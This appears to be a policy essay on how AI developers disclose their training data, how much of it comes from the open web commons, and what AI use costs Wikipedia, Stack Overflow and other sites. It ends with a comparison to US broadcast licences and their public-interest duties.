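Frontier developers now publish short summaries of their training data because EU law requires it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes its template as a "common minimal baseline", and the template asks for size in broad brackets. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI chose the highest bracket for text, more than ten trillion tokens. It named one public dataset, Common Crawl, and described the rest by type. It said its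 own crawling ran from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, although OpenAI was founded in December 2015.

OpenAI also trained the model on conversations from users of products such as ChatGPT, and on examples that it paid professionals to create. It used synthetic data from three earlier GPT models and from specialised models, some of them from other companies. OpenAI ticked neither yes nor no when asked whether it had licensing agreements with rightholders. It wrote that its partnerships may include access to private material such as archives.

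Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family in one document and names no dataset. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists public datasets, crawled pages, licensed data and user data, which are much the same kinds of source as OpenAI lists. Anthropic adds an unusual source for Claude Opus 5, whose training data may include employees' use of unreleased models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the data only as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data.

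None of the three companies gives a percentage for any source, so a developer could halve the share of web text from one model to the next without changing its summary. OpenAI described the training text for GPT-5.5 in the same terms it later used for GPT-6 Astra.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, grades these summaries. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL found that most developers who used Common Crawl did not report which version. Common Crawl dates its archives, so an outsider who knew the version could look up the pages. No developer had listed the websites it crawled. AIAL's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, covers 80 summaries and 46 more models that seem to need one. GPT-6 Astra scored C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Small open developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative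 received the top grades.

The developers that document their training data best are the least like the frontier companies, which can afford to license archives and which collect chats from millions of users. The shares in the table are the best evidence available, but they only weakly indicate what GPT-6 Astra or Claude was trained on.

### Documents, tokens and computing power

In Olmo 3's training data, academic PDFs are 2 percent of the documents but nearly 14 percent of the tokens, because papers are long. Code files are short, so GitHub supplies about 14 percent of the documents and 7 percent of the tokens.

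Developers also repeat good text. The institute had 137 billion tokens of code but trained Olmo 3 on 409 billion, using a typical file about three times. That raised code's share from 1.5 percent of the available data to 6.9 percent of the training mix. The institute also scored each web page for quality and used the best ones up to seven times. OPEN-1B's developers used no document twice, though they left in near-duplicates.

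Much of the copied material is never used for training. The institute started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. It filtered them for spam, length and language, then removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion. About 3.2 billion went into the training mix. A rule about what a developer copied would therefore cover about eighty times as many web documents as a rule about what it trained on.

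Suppose a law applied to any model that gets at least half of its training data from the commons. A hypothetical company has 80 million open web pages, averaging 500 tokens each, and 20 million licensed reports, averaging 3,000 tokens each. It pre-trains a model on the web pages twice and the reports once, which takes 70 percent of its computing power. The other 30 percent goes to reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems the company wrote itself.

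| What the law counts | Commons | Other | Commons share | 50% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 80 million | 20 million | 80% | Met |
| Tokens in the corpus | 40 billion | 60 billion | 40% | Not met |
| Tokens processed in pre-training | 80 billion | 60 billion | 57% | Met |
| Computing power, all stages | 40 units | 60 units | 40% | Not met |

The last row assumes that every pre-training token takes the same compute to process, whatever its source, so the commons accounts for 57 percent of 70 percent. Counting pre-training steps instead of tokens would give the same result, since each step normally processes a fixed number of tokens.

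The company could also change some of these results without changing what the model learns. If it split every report into ten files, it would have 200 million licensed documents, and the commons share of documents would drop from 80 to 29 percent. The share of tokens processed is harder to manipulate this way, but a company could still get under the threshold by adding synthetic text, if the law counted that text as the company's own.

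### Synthetic data, distillation and reinforcement learning

The mix of training data changes as training goes on. Web pages make up 69.9 percent of the first stage of A.X K2's pre-training, 25.8 percent of the second and 10.5 percent of the last. The first stage uses 6.4 trillion of the roughly 8.2 trillion tokens, so web pages make up about 60 percent of the total if each stage kept to its planned proportions. Olmo 3's second stage uses 100 billion tokens, chosen to improve particular skills, and about 58 percent of them are synthetic.

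Much of this synthetic text reworks material from the commons. The institute had Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model write questions and answers about Wikipedia passages. These supplied 3 billion tokens to the second stage, more than the 2.5 billion that Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied directly to the first. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions. Both datasets would be included in a count based on where the information came from, but not in one limited to human writing.

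Rewriting can also change which licence applies. The institute wanted to use an existing set of mathematical web pages that Meta's Llama models had rewritten, but Llama's licence restricted the set's use. The institute instead had another model, Qwen3, rewrite the same kind of pages with the same instructions, and used the result. Both datasets depended on the people who wrote the original pages.

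Training a model on a stronger model's output is called distillation. Olmo 3's second training stage includes 246 million tokens of worked reasoning from Google's Gemini, so Olmo 3 learned indirectly from Gemini's training data. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model whose developers built their corpus from datasets released by the chipmaker NVIDIA, including synthetic questions and answers.

One could try to count this indirect use with the formula *s* + *d* × *c*, where *s* is the share of a model's data that comes straight from the commons, *d* is the share that a teacher model wrote, and *c* is the commons share of the teacher's own data. Suppose a model gets 40 percent of its data directly from the commons and 30 percent from a teacher. It fails the 50 percent test if the teacher's output is not counted. If the teacher got 70 percent of its data from the commons, the total is 61 percent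 and the model passes. For a teacher like Gemini, nobody outside Google knows *c*. The formula also assumes, by convention rather than from any measurement, that a model's output reflects its sources in proportion to their size.

Licensed and user data usually lower the commons share, but the categories overlap. A developer may license a newspaper's archive and also find many of the same articles in Common Crawl. A user may paste a Wikipedia article into a chat.

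Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because the model generates most of the text itself. It attempts a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. The only outside data may be the problem and its answer. Reinforcement learning made little difference to Olmo 3's overall commons share because base training took over 90 percent of the computing power, although the institute later continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips. A company that used half its computing power for reinforcement learning could report a much smaller commons share, even though its model would still rely on what it had learned from human text to make sensible attempts.

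In 2023, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar proposed that a public trust should control access to web data, and warned that model-generated data could make human data less central. By 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all reported using synthetic data, but none had disclosed how much.

### Experiments on what a source contributes

A source's size is a poor measure of its usefulness. Data attribution is the attempt to estimate how much each source contributes to what a model can do, most directly by training with and without it and comparing test scores. *ANNA* (2022) compared a model trained on 12 gigabytes of Wikipedia with one trained on the same text plus C4, a 580-gigabyte collection of cleaned web pages. On SQuAD, a test in which the model must find the answer in a passage, adding C4 raised one score only from 85.51 to 85.90 and the other from 90.99 to 91.02. The model trained on Wikipedia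 alone therefore did almost as well, but SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which gives that source an advantage.

The result was very different for T5, a Google model that had to answer questions from memory. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) reports that training T5 from scratch on Wikipedia alone made it much worse, even though Wikipedia contained every answer to one of the tests. Extra training on Wikipedia after the usual web text had almost no effect. But when the researchers hid names and dates in Wikipedia sentences and trained the model to fill them in, its scores rose significantly. How much Wikipedia contributed depended on the test and the training method as well as the text.

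Retraining a large model without each source in turn is expensive, so *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024) instead used unlearning, which adjusts a trained model so that it forgets part of its data. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the model scored 18.28 after forgetting C4, a huge collection of web pages, 7.15 after forgetting books, and 5.9 after forgetting C programs. C programs are unlikely to be a better source of general knowledge than C4. The facts in C4 probably also appeared elsewhere in the data, or forgetting the code damaged other parts of the model.

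The Allen Institute's tests for Olmo 3 measured what a dataset adds near the end of training. The researchers trained a partly finished model on five billion tokens of the new dataset and five billion of ordinary web text, then compared it with one given ten billion tokens of web text instead. Questions rewritten from Reddit material raised scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, by 3 points. In a similar test, questions rewritten from Wikipedia added nearly 2 points on a group of question-answering tests. The tests cannot separate how much of these gains came from the volunteers' material and how much from the rewriting.

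Overlap between sources is a problem for all such experiments. If a fact appears in Wikipedia and on a hundred sites that copied it, removing Wikipedia or any one of the copies has almost no effect on the model. Such overlap is common. After the first filters, 67 percent of the web documents for Olmo 3 were exact duplicates. From each group of near-identical pages, the institute kept the one that Common Crawl had collected most recently, so it could keep a copy and discard the original. The measured effect of one person's data is smaller still. Chan and Bradley note that a few data points probably make no significant difference, which is why one person who withholds their data has no bargaining power.

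Even a perfect measurement of this kind would not settle who deserves credit. Moral credit may depend on how much effort people put in, what they agreed to and whether they have already been paid, none of which affects a test score. The institute found that five billion tokens of mostly synthetic mathematics raised Olmo 3's score on a test of school word problems by 38 points, but this does not show that whoever designed those exercises deserves more than ten times as much credit as the people who wrote the Reddit discussions.

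Economic credit is a separate matter because the price of data depends on what the buyer could use instead. A developer has little reason to pay for a Wikipedia article it can download free, no matter how much the article improves the model. But it may pay a great deal for a private archive that improves the model only slightly, if its competitors cannot get the same material.

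## Studies of what AI use does to the commons

### The paradox of reuse

Readers who get Wikipedia's facts from a chatbot or search engine have less reason to visit the site. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, has warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. A site funded by advertising would lose income directly. This is usually called the paradox of reuse, because a site's content can reach more people while fewer of them help keep the site going.

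A made-up example shows how the losses could add up. An encyclopedia gets a million visits a month. One visit in 1,000 leads to a $10 donation and one in 10,000 produces a new editor, so each month it receives $10,000 and gains 100 editors. Its servers cost $8,000 a month, leaving a surplus of $2,000, and 100 editors leave each month, so their number is stable. Then AI answers replace a tenth of the visits, and crawlers add a fifth to the server bill. Donations fall to $9,000 and the bill rises to $9,600, leaving a monthly deficit of $600. Only 90 new editors join each month, so the number of editors falls by ten a month.

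The example assumes that the lost visits were as likely as any others to lead to a donation or an edit. If AI mostly replaces quick checks of a date or a spelling, the site would lose fewer donations and edits than the example suggests. A measured fall in visits therefore doesn't show that contributions fell as much.

### Question-and-answer sites

Researchers have studied Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, more than any other site. The simplest studies compare activity before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) counted 212,775 questions with accepted answers before the release and 157,187 after it, a drop of 26 percent. But *Good Question!* (2026) notes that contributions had already been falling for years, so part of the drop would probably have happened anyway.

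*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared Stack Overflow with its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and two mathematics sites, all of which ChatGPT was less likely to have affected. Posting on Stack Overflow fell 15.6 percent relative to the others. The journal version, by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), put the fall at about 25 percent within six months. The comparison helps account for changes that affected all the sites, but anything else that hurt only Stack Overflow in those months would still look like an effect of ChatGPT.

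Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, found no such fall in Reddit advice communities. They compared 26 of these communities, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities, on subjects such as knitting, where a chatbot is a poorer substitute. Between December 2021 to May 2022 and the same months a year later, posts in the advice communities rose 5.1 percent relative to the hobby ones, and the 95 percent confidence interval excluded any fall larger than 3.4 percent. Judging by text detectors, the share of AI-written posts increased only two to three percentage points more in the advice communities, probably too little to hide a large loss of human posts.

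Ibrahim and Zaki also ran their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when its true effect must be zero. Posting trends in different types of community were already diverging at rates comparable to the published estimates. For example, posts in communities for idle curiosity fell 18.3 percent after the launch, but they had already been falling about 18 percent a year for at least five years.

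This doesn't rule out an effect of ChatGPT on Stack Overflow, since Reddit offers company as well as answers. But it does mean that the 25 percent estimate depends on how well the comparison sites match Stack Overflow. The main Reddit result also covers only the first six months. By 2024–25 the advice communities had gained 24 percent relative to the hobby ones, but by then Google had signed a licensing deal with Reddit and changed how search results appeared, so the later figure is weak evidence about AI's effect.

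How much the public loses also depends on which questions disappear. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed over two million Stack Overflow questions from 2020 to 2025 and used an AI model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 of them. Basic questions fell from 33 percent of the total before ChatGPT to about 7 percent three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 percent. The share of advanced questions can rise, however, without anyone asking more of them. The basic questions disappeared mainly from topics on which the site already had plenty of material. Many were probably already answered there, so counts of posts may overstate the loss of knowledge.

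### Wikipedia's readers and editors

In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views had fallen about 8 percent from the same months of 2024, according to the Pew Research Center. The foundation suspected that AI search and social media had contributed to the fall. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* explains that the foundation had just discovered that some apparently human traffic came from bots built to avoid detection, and had reclassified the figures for March to August. If similar bots had also inflated the 2024 counts, the true fall in human readers would be smaller. In *Wikipedia at 25*, Henner (2026), a former chair of the foundation's board, puts the fall in page views since 2016 at 9 percent, while the internet grew by 83 percent. A gap that large probably has causes besides AI.

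*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of one AI product. In May 2024, Google began showing all US users AI Overviews, which are AI-written answers above the search results, but it did not do so in the European Union until 2025. The paper used this delay to compare about half a million English Wikipedia articles with the German and French articles on the same subjects from December 2023 to December 2024. Visits from search engines to the English articles fell 5.45 percent relative to the German articles and 4.82 percent relative to the French, or about 100 million visits a month. Only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on people who saw the summaries was probably larger.

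The estimate depends on the assumption that English traffic would otherwise have moved in step with German and French traffic. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that the result holds for departures from this pattern up to 35 or 40 percent as large as the biggest one before the launch. A larger unrelated shock could still explain it. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the measure of referrals. But Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a two-week field experiment with 1,000 users that also found that the summaries substantially reduced clicks on ordinary search results.

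The evidence on editing is much weaker. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost views relative to others. They may also have received fewer edits, especially the newer ones, but that result was inconclusive. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) describes the research on participation as mixed, since language models make it easier to start editing but also raise the standard of contributions. Editors may respond more slowly than readers. So far, studies have shown that AI summaries have reduced visits to Wikipedia somewhat, but not that this has reduced the number of editors.

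The foundation is planning for further losses. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) called the change structural, not temporary. One target is to keep the fall in page views from Google below 10 percent by the end of December, according to The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's editor-run newspaper.

### What crawlers cost their hosts

The Wikimedia Foundation reported that the bandwidth people and programs used to download its images and videos grew by 50 percent between January 2024 and April 2025. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, foundation staff members Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) attribute the growth largely to programs that collect openly licensed images for AI models.

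Crawlers are expensive for Wikimedia partly because they request pages that its caches don't hold. The caches are servers that store copies of popular pages and can answer requests without involving the main data centre. Human readers mostly want popular pages, but crawlers visit everything, and their requests for obscure pages go on to the main data centre. Bots therefore account for 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of the most expensive traffic, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*. These figures cover all bots, though some later papers, including *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), mistakenly attribute them to AI bots alone. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* also cites an experiment in which researchers sent simulated AI traffic to a caching server. The proportion of requests that the cache could not answer doubled when AI traffic reached a quarter of the total.

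Smaller institutions have less spare capacity. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025) surveyed libraries, museums, archives and their hosting services in Europe, North America and Oceania. Of 43 respondents, 39 had seen a recent increase in traffic. Bots collecting AI training data were blamed by 27 of those 39, and seven more thought such bots might be contributing. Many noticed only when the traffic took their collections offline. Weinberg warns of strong response bias, because institutions in trouble were more likely to answer. Few had tracked bots beforehand, and some bots hide their origin, so the respondents' explanations are partly guesswork.

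*Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) estimates that AI crawlers and other bots made up 80 to 95 percent of traffic over 20 days to the site of a community organisation in New York State that publishes local water-quality data. The main sign of bot traffic was that requests for regional data came from all over the world. The crawlers slowed the site for human visitors. Open-source projects report similar problems, according to Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025).

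Some of this cost is avoidable. The programmer Simon Willison points out that Wikipedia offers its content as bulk downloads, so a developer who wants all of it does not need to fetch the pages one by one.

### Sites that close to crawlers

A website can use a robots.txt file to ask particular crawlers to stay away. Longpre and colleagues audited these files and the terms of service for the websites behind widely used training datasets. They found that restrictions aimed at AI rose rapidly within one year, according to *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026). In July 2025, Cloudflare, which carries over 16 percent of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default. Over the next six months, nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked ordinary search crawlers, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026).

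Loss of visitors is one likely motive. Cloudflare calculates how many pages a company's crawlers request for each visitor the company sends to a site. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that in one week of June 2025 this ratio was about 70,900 for Anthropic and about five for conventional search. The gap later narrowed, but the AI platform that crawled most heavily still fetched hundreds of times more pages per visitor than search did. These figures are averages over many sites, and they do not measure how many visits a site would have had without AI.

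Blocking can also hurt the sites that do it. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* also cites a comparison of large news publishers in which those that blocked AI crawlers had lower traffic than those that did not. Robots.txt doesn't reliably keep crawlers out, either. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* cites a study which found that scrapers comply less as the instructions become stricter, and that AI search crawlers rarely check the file at all. Robots.txt may therefore keep out archivists who follow it without stopping scrapers that ignore it.

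Contracts also close some material to the public. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, the product of a workshop at the European Commission's research centre, cites digitised public-domain books over which companies claim exclusive rights for AI training. Reducing crawler traffic would not restore public access to these books.

### Whether people stop contributing

In August 2020 Unsplash, a website for free photographs, released data on 25,000 of its images for any use, including commercial AI. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) used the release as a natural experiment, comparing photographers whose work was included with those whose work was not. Photographers whose work was included left the site at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed cut their monthly uploads by about 40 percent. Professionals and successful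 photographers reacted most strongly. People with several images in the release reduced their activity almost twice as much as people with one.

Unsplash had chosen nature photographs that its editors had featured, so the two groups may have differed from the start. But the photographers' activity on Instagram didn't change in the same way, which makes a general loss of interest unlikely. Unsplash's licence already let anyone use the images commercially, so people can evidently withhold work because of a use they have permitted. A developer with a sound legal defence may therefore still weaken the source it relies on. It is uncertain whether encyclopedia editors would react as the photographers did, because photographers may hope to sell their work.

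Interviews in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) suggest that some people, including volunteer moderators of online communities, are "reluctant data contributors" who would withdraw their data from AI training if they had the information and the choice. Such interviews can explain people's reasons but can't show how many share them. Recognition is another reason to contribute. *Good Question!* describes an experiment in which researchers gave randomly chosen Stack Overflow users positive feedback, which affected how much they asked and answered. When a chatbot passes on an answer without naming its author, the author misses out on that kind of feedback.

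### A model of open-source software

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of what happens when AI agents choose and assemble open-source packages for their users. AI makes software cheaper to write, which encourages people to start projects. But users who work through an agent don't read the documentation, report bugs or discover the maintainer's paid services.

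The key assumption is that maintainers earn only from direct users. If a share *v* of users works through AI, the maintainer's reward per user falls to 1 − *v* of its former level, and the number of shared packages eventually falls in the same proportion. With *v* at 70 percent, the reward falls by 70 percent, but cheaper development could offset a fall of only about 11 percent. To sustain the old rate of new projects, AI users would have to bring in at least 84 percent as much per head as direct users, or maintainers would need 84 percent of their income to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software.

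The experience of Tailwind CSS, a popular tool for designing web pages, fits the model well. Its creator reported that visits to its documentation had fallen about 40 percent since early 2023 and revenue nearly 80 percent, although more people were using the tool. But Koren and colleagues also cite a market report in which large enterprises accounted for 69 percent of spending on open-source services in 2022. Maintainers who live on such contracts, or on an employer's salary, depend less on visits. If only professional developers used AI, and ordinary users still dealt with projects directly, the model would predict more new projects and better software. The prediction of collapse therefore applies mainly to small projects that depend on being noticed.

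### Benefits to the commons

The best-documented benefit comes from Korean Wikipedia, where a volunteer built WikiVault, an AI tool used mainly to translate English articles. Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, found that in the tool's first ten months, 55 editors used it to produce 11.1 percent of new articles and 27 percent of all added content. Editors then struggled to review so much text, and the community eventually limited the tool's use. The translations also carried over English Wikipedia editors' judgements about what to include. The volunteers who built the tool and checked its output deserve much of the credit, so the developer of the underlying model could not count the whole gain as its own contribution.

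Research that Koren and colleagues cite also linked AI use to a 3.6 percent rise in quarterly code contributions among 170,000 developers on GitHub. More contributions can mean more work for maintainers. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said that 20 percent of the security reports the project received in 2025 were worthless AI-generated text. A study that Ibrahim and Zaki cite found that AI Overviews raised comments by 12 percent in Reddit communities that Google indexed, perhaps because the summaries often link to Reddit. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* lists better metadata for large collections as another possible benefit but does not measure it.

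Paid access could return money to the commons as well. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, sells companies fast, structured access to content that remains free for everyone else. These fees can cover servers and replace lost donations, but they do not bring in new editors.

### What a duty to repair would cover

The case for repair is clearest for server costs. Hosts can often see who is making the requests, and the developer could have avoided much of the expense by using bulk downloads or crawling more slowly. *Terms.txt* reports that training accounted for 79 percent of requests by AI-specific crawlers on Cloudflare's network in July 2025, so this cost is connected to training. *Mining the commons* complains about subsidy on behalf of Wikipedia's donors, which is fair for the extra traffic but not for Wikimedia's whole budget.

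Lost visits are harder to classify as damage. A better encyclopedia would also take readers from Wikipedia, and nobody would expect its publisher to pay compensation. Wikipedia's licence permits reuse, even if a critic objects that an AI summary competes using Wikipedia's own work. The measured loss comes from displaying answers, whatever the model trained on, so a search company that summarised Wikipedia with a model trained only on licensed books could cause the same loss. A duty to repair would therefore fall on companies that crawl heavily or replace visits, and could miss a developer that trained on a bulk download and sold a model for an unrelated purpose.

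It is also often unclear whom to pay. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* notes that often no single body owns or controls a commons and could receive support on its behalf. Hosts can bill for servers, but nobody can claim payment for the potential editors who never joined, and researchers have not yet established how many there are.

For the hypothetical encyclopedia, full repair would cost $2,600 a month, with $1,600 for servers and $1,000 for lost donations. That amount would not depend on the companies' profits or on how dangerous their models are, so evidence of damage does not support a claim to share in the gains or a duty to disclose risks.

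## Spectrum licences: what broadcasters and mobile carriers owed in return

A government can give a company something valuable and require duties in return, even if the company has done no damage. American broadcasters have used the airwaves on such terms since 1927, and the media scholar Philip Napoli has argued that companies built on other people's data should have similar duties. The comparison may help the case for duties on AI developers, depending on how the bargain with broadcasters turned out and how closely training data resemble a radio frequency.

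### A licence in return for public service

Two nearby stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, and listeners may hear neither. This hardly mattered while stations were few, and under a 1912 law almost anyone who asked for a licence could have one (Varona, 2004, *Changing Channels and Bridging Divides*). But the number of stations jumped from 23 to 570 in the year to December 1922. Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, tried to deny licences to stations that might cause interference, but courts ruled in 1923 and 1926 that the law didn't give him that power. Stations changed frequencies as they liked and raised their power to drown out newcomers. The Supreme Court later wrote that so many stations were on the air that none could be heard.

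Radio in the 1920s was a much better example of Hardin's tragedy than the digital commons is, because every added transmitter made the others less useful. Broadcasters wanted rules, and Hoover said in 1924 that theirs was probably the only American industry unanimously in favour of being regulated.

In the Radio Act of 1927, Congress created a commission to grant licences where this would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Communications Act of 1934 kept that standard and gave the job to a permanent agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Under the 1934 Act, a licensee may use a channel but does not own it. The licence was free, lasted three years at first, and kept everyone else in the area off the frequency. In return, the broadcaster had to serve the public, an arrangement lawyers call the public trustee model.

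Neither Act defined the public interest. The lawyer Louis Caldwell wrote in 1930 that the phrase meant about as little as any Congress could have used and still given the commission the standard the Constitution required. The first commission worked out a meaning case by case. In 1928 it refused to let 62 stations continue, for faults such as false statements, personal attacks and too much recorded music. Two years later it refused to renew the licence of a Kansas station whose owner, Dr John Brinkley, diagnosed listeners on air and recommended medicines he sold.

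The FCC was more lenient. In 1946 it issued a staff report, known as the Blue Book, which asked stations for an "adequate" amount of coverage of public issues and a "reasonable" number of programmes without sponsors. The broadcasters' trade association lobbied against it for three months, and the FCC backed away. A new statement in 1960 listed fourteen elements of good service, including sports and entertainment, so almost any station would provide at least one. FCC staff recommended renewals in batches of up to several hundred. In 1967 the commission renewed 265 licences in three states at once, although two commissioners objected that 39 of the stations gave less than 1 percent of their schedules to public affairs.

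### The scarcity argument in *Red Lion*

The fairness doctrine imposed a more definite duty, requiring stations to cover important controversies in their communities and give opposing views a reasonable opportunity to be heard. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, would normally stop the government from imposing such a rule on a newspaper. When the FCC told a radio company in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, to give free airtime to an author whom one of its programmes had attacked, the company argued that the amendment should protect stations too.

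The Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Many more people want to broadcast than there are frequencies.
2. If they all broadcast, nobody can hear them, so the government has to choose among them.
3. Nobody has a constitutional right to a licence that others must go without.
4. So the government may require those it chooses to carry views other than their own, for the benefit of the audience.

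The economist Ronald Coase had already attacked premise 2. He pointed out in 1959 that land and paper are scarce too, but prices, rather than the government, determine who gets them. If the government sold frequencies to the highest bidder, it could prevent interference without judging anyone's programmes. Later critics attacked premise 1. In 2000 the network CBS told the FCC that the growing number and variety of media outlets had made the scarcity argument invalid.

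Coase's objection is the stronger of the two, because the FCC has auctioned mobile frequencies since 1994. But television stations did not buy their frequencies at auction, so the objection doesn't fully answer *Red Lion*. Scarcity makes an exclusive licence valuable, so a company that receives one for free has less ground to complain about conditions, and the public might expect something in return.

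### Repeal and the free digital channels

In the 1980s, the FCC removed most of the specific duties. Its chairman, Mark Fowler, called television "a toaster with pictures" and thought competition for viewers would serve the public better than rules about content. The commission stopped requiring stations to air minimum amounts of public affairs programming, limit advertising, keep programme logs or interview local people about their community's needs. It cut the renewal application to a postcard. In 1987 it abolished the fairness doctrine, saying that it discouraged broadcasters from speaking. The general duty to serve the public interest remained in the statute, but in 1993 the FCC ruled that stations devoted almost entirely to home shopping were fulfilling it.

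Digital television gave Congress a chance to renegotiate what broadcasters owed. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, each existing station received a second channel for digital broadcasts. Senators Robert Dole and John McCain wanted broadcasters to bid for the new channels, as companies in other digital services did. Broadcasters replied that as public trustees they should not have to pay, and Congress gave them the channels free.

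Varona puts the value of the gift at $70 billion, although published estimates ranged from $12.5 billion to $365 billion. Broadcasters said the new channel was only a loan, because each station would hand back its old one after the switch, and the station owner Belo put the industry's conversion costs at $17 billion. An accurate figure would subtract those costs and the value of the returned channels, and count the extra uses of a digital channel, which can carry several programmes at once, as well as data and subscription services. The $70 billion estimate therefore shows that the channels were very valuable, but is a poor measure of broadcasters' net gain.

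Congress set one specific price, a fee of 5 percent of gross revenue from certain extra services on the digital channels. For everything else it repeated the old promise to serve the public interest and left the details for later. In 1998 a presidential advisory committee recommended minimum amounts of public affairs programming and free airtime for candidates. The FCC opened an inquiry the next year. CBS argued in the inquiry that nobody could own spectrum, so the public did not own it either. The inquiry was still open in 2004 and had produced no new duties. By then broadcasters had held the channels for years, and the government had little left to offer in exchange for new duties. Anyone negotiating with AI developers over public text would start from a similar position, because developers already have copies.

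### What the public received

Varona calls the public trustee model "a failure since its inception", and most of the evidence comes from counts of local programming. A 2003 study found that 45 commercial stations in seven media markets gave less than 0.5 percent of their schedules to local public affairs and 14.4 percent to home shopping and infomercials. The stations aired three times as many reruns of the comedy *Seinfeld* as local public affairs programmes.

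Napoli had reached a similar result in 2000. In a two-week sample of 142 stations, local public affairs programming filled 156.5 of 47,712 hours, or 0.3 percent. The comparable figure for 1973 to 1979, before the FCC dropped its programming minimums, was 4.6 percent. A third survey, covering forty stations in five markets, found 0.35 percent overall and none in three of the markets.

These studies leave out ordinary news, which broadcasters say is a large part of their service to local people. The omission matters less for elections, because researchers examined election coverage in the news itself. A study of 122 stations in the seven weeks before the 2002 elections found that only 44 percent of local news broadcasts covered any political campaign.

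Repeal probably explains part of the fall from 4.6 to 0.3 percent, but cable television also spread between the two measurements and gave stations new competition for viewers. Napoli found that individual stations in more competitive markets aired neither more nor less local public affairs programming. This finding is evidence against Fowler's prediction that competition would supply such programmes, and it also makes competition a less likely cause of the decline.

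Stations had little reason to fear the regulator. Varona reports that by 2004 the FCC had not penalised any television licensee for failing its public-interest obligations in over 25 years. Varona favours replacing those obligations with subsidies from television companies for internet access in poor areas, and so has an interest in showing that the old model failed. But the count of penalties doesn't depend on that proposal, and it is consistent with the FCC's habit of approving renewals in batches.

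Specific duties worked somewhat better, though the evidence is thin. The Children's Television Act of 1990 required stations to serve children's educational needs but set no amount. Some stations claimed that *The Flintstones* and *The Jetsons* met this requirement. In 1996 the FCC added a guideline of three hours of educational children's programmes a week, the only such numerical expectation of broadcasters. According to a 1997 newspaper report that Varona cites, many broadcasters met it by relabelling their Saturday-morning entertainment instead of making new programmes.

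The three-hour minimum made the duty to air educational programming easier to enforce. In 2007 the Spanish-language network Univision agreed to pay $24 million after counting soap operas towards its three hours. The FCC would have found it much harder to prove that Univision had neglected the public interest in general. But the minimum still depended on a definition of "educational" that stations could stretch.

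Price rules have a similar weakness. Before elections, a station must charge federal candidates no more than its lowest rate for the same kind of advertising slot. An advocacy group found that stations still raised the rates candidates paid by 53 percent in the two months before the 2002 elections. The rule ties a candidate's price to what other advertisers pay, so it doesn't protect candidates when a station raises its prices for everyone.

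### The early review of ABC's licences

The FCC had rarely enforced the general duty but had kept the power to do so. In 2026, a federal judge found that the agency had probably used its licensing power to punish a television network for its speech.

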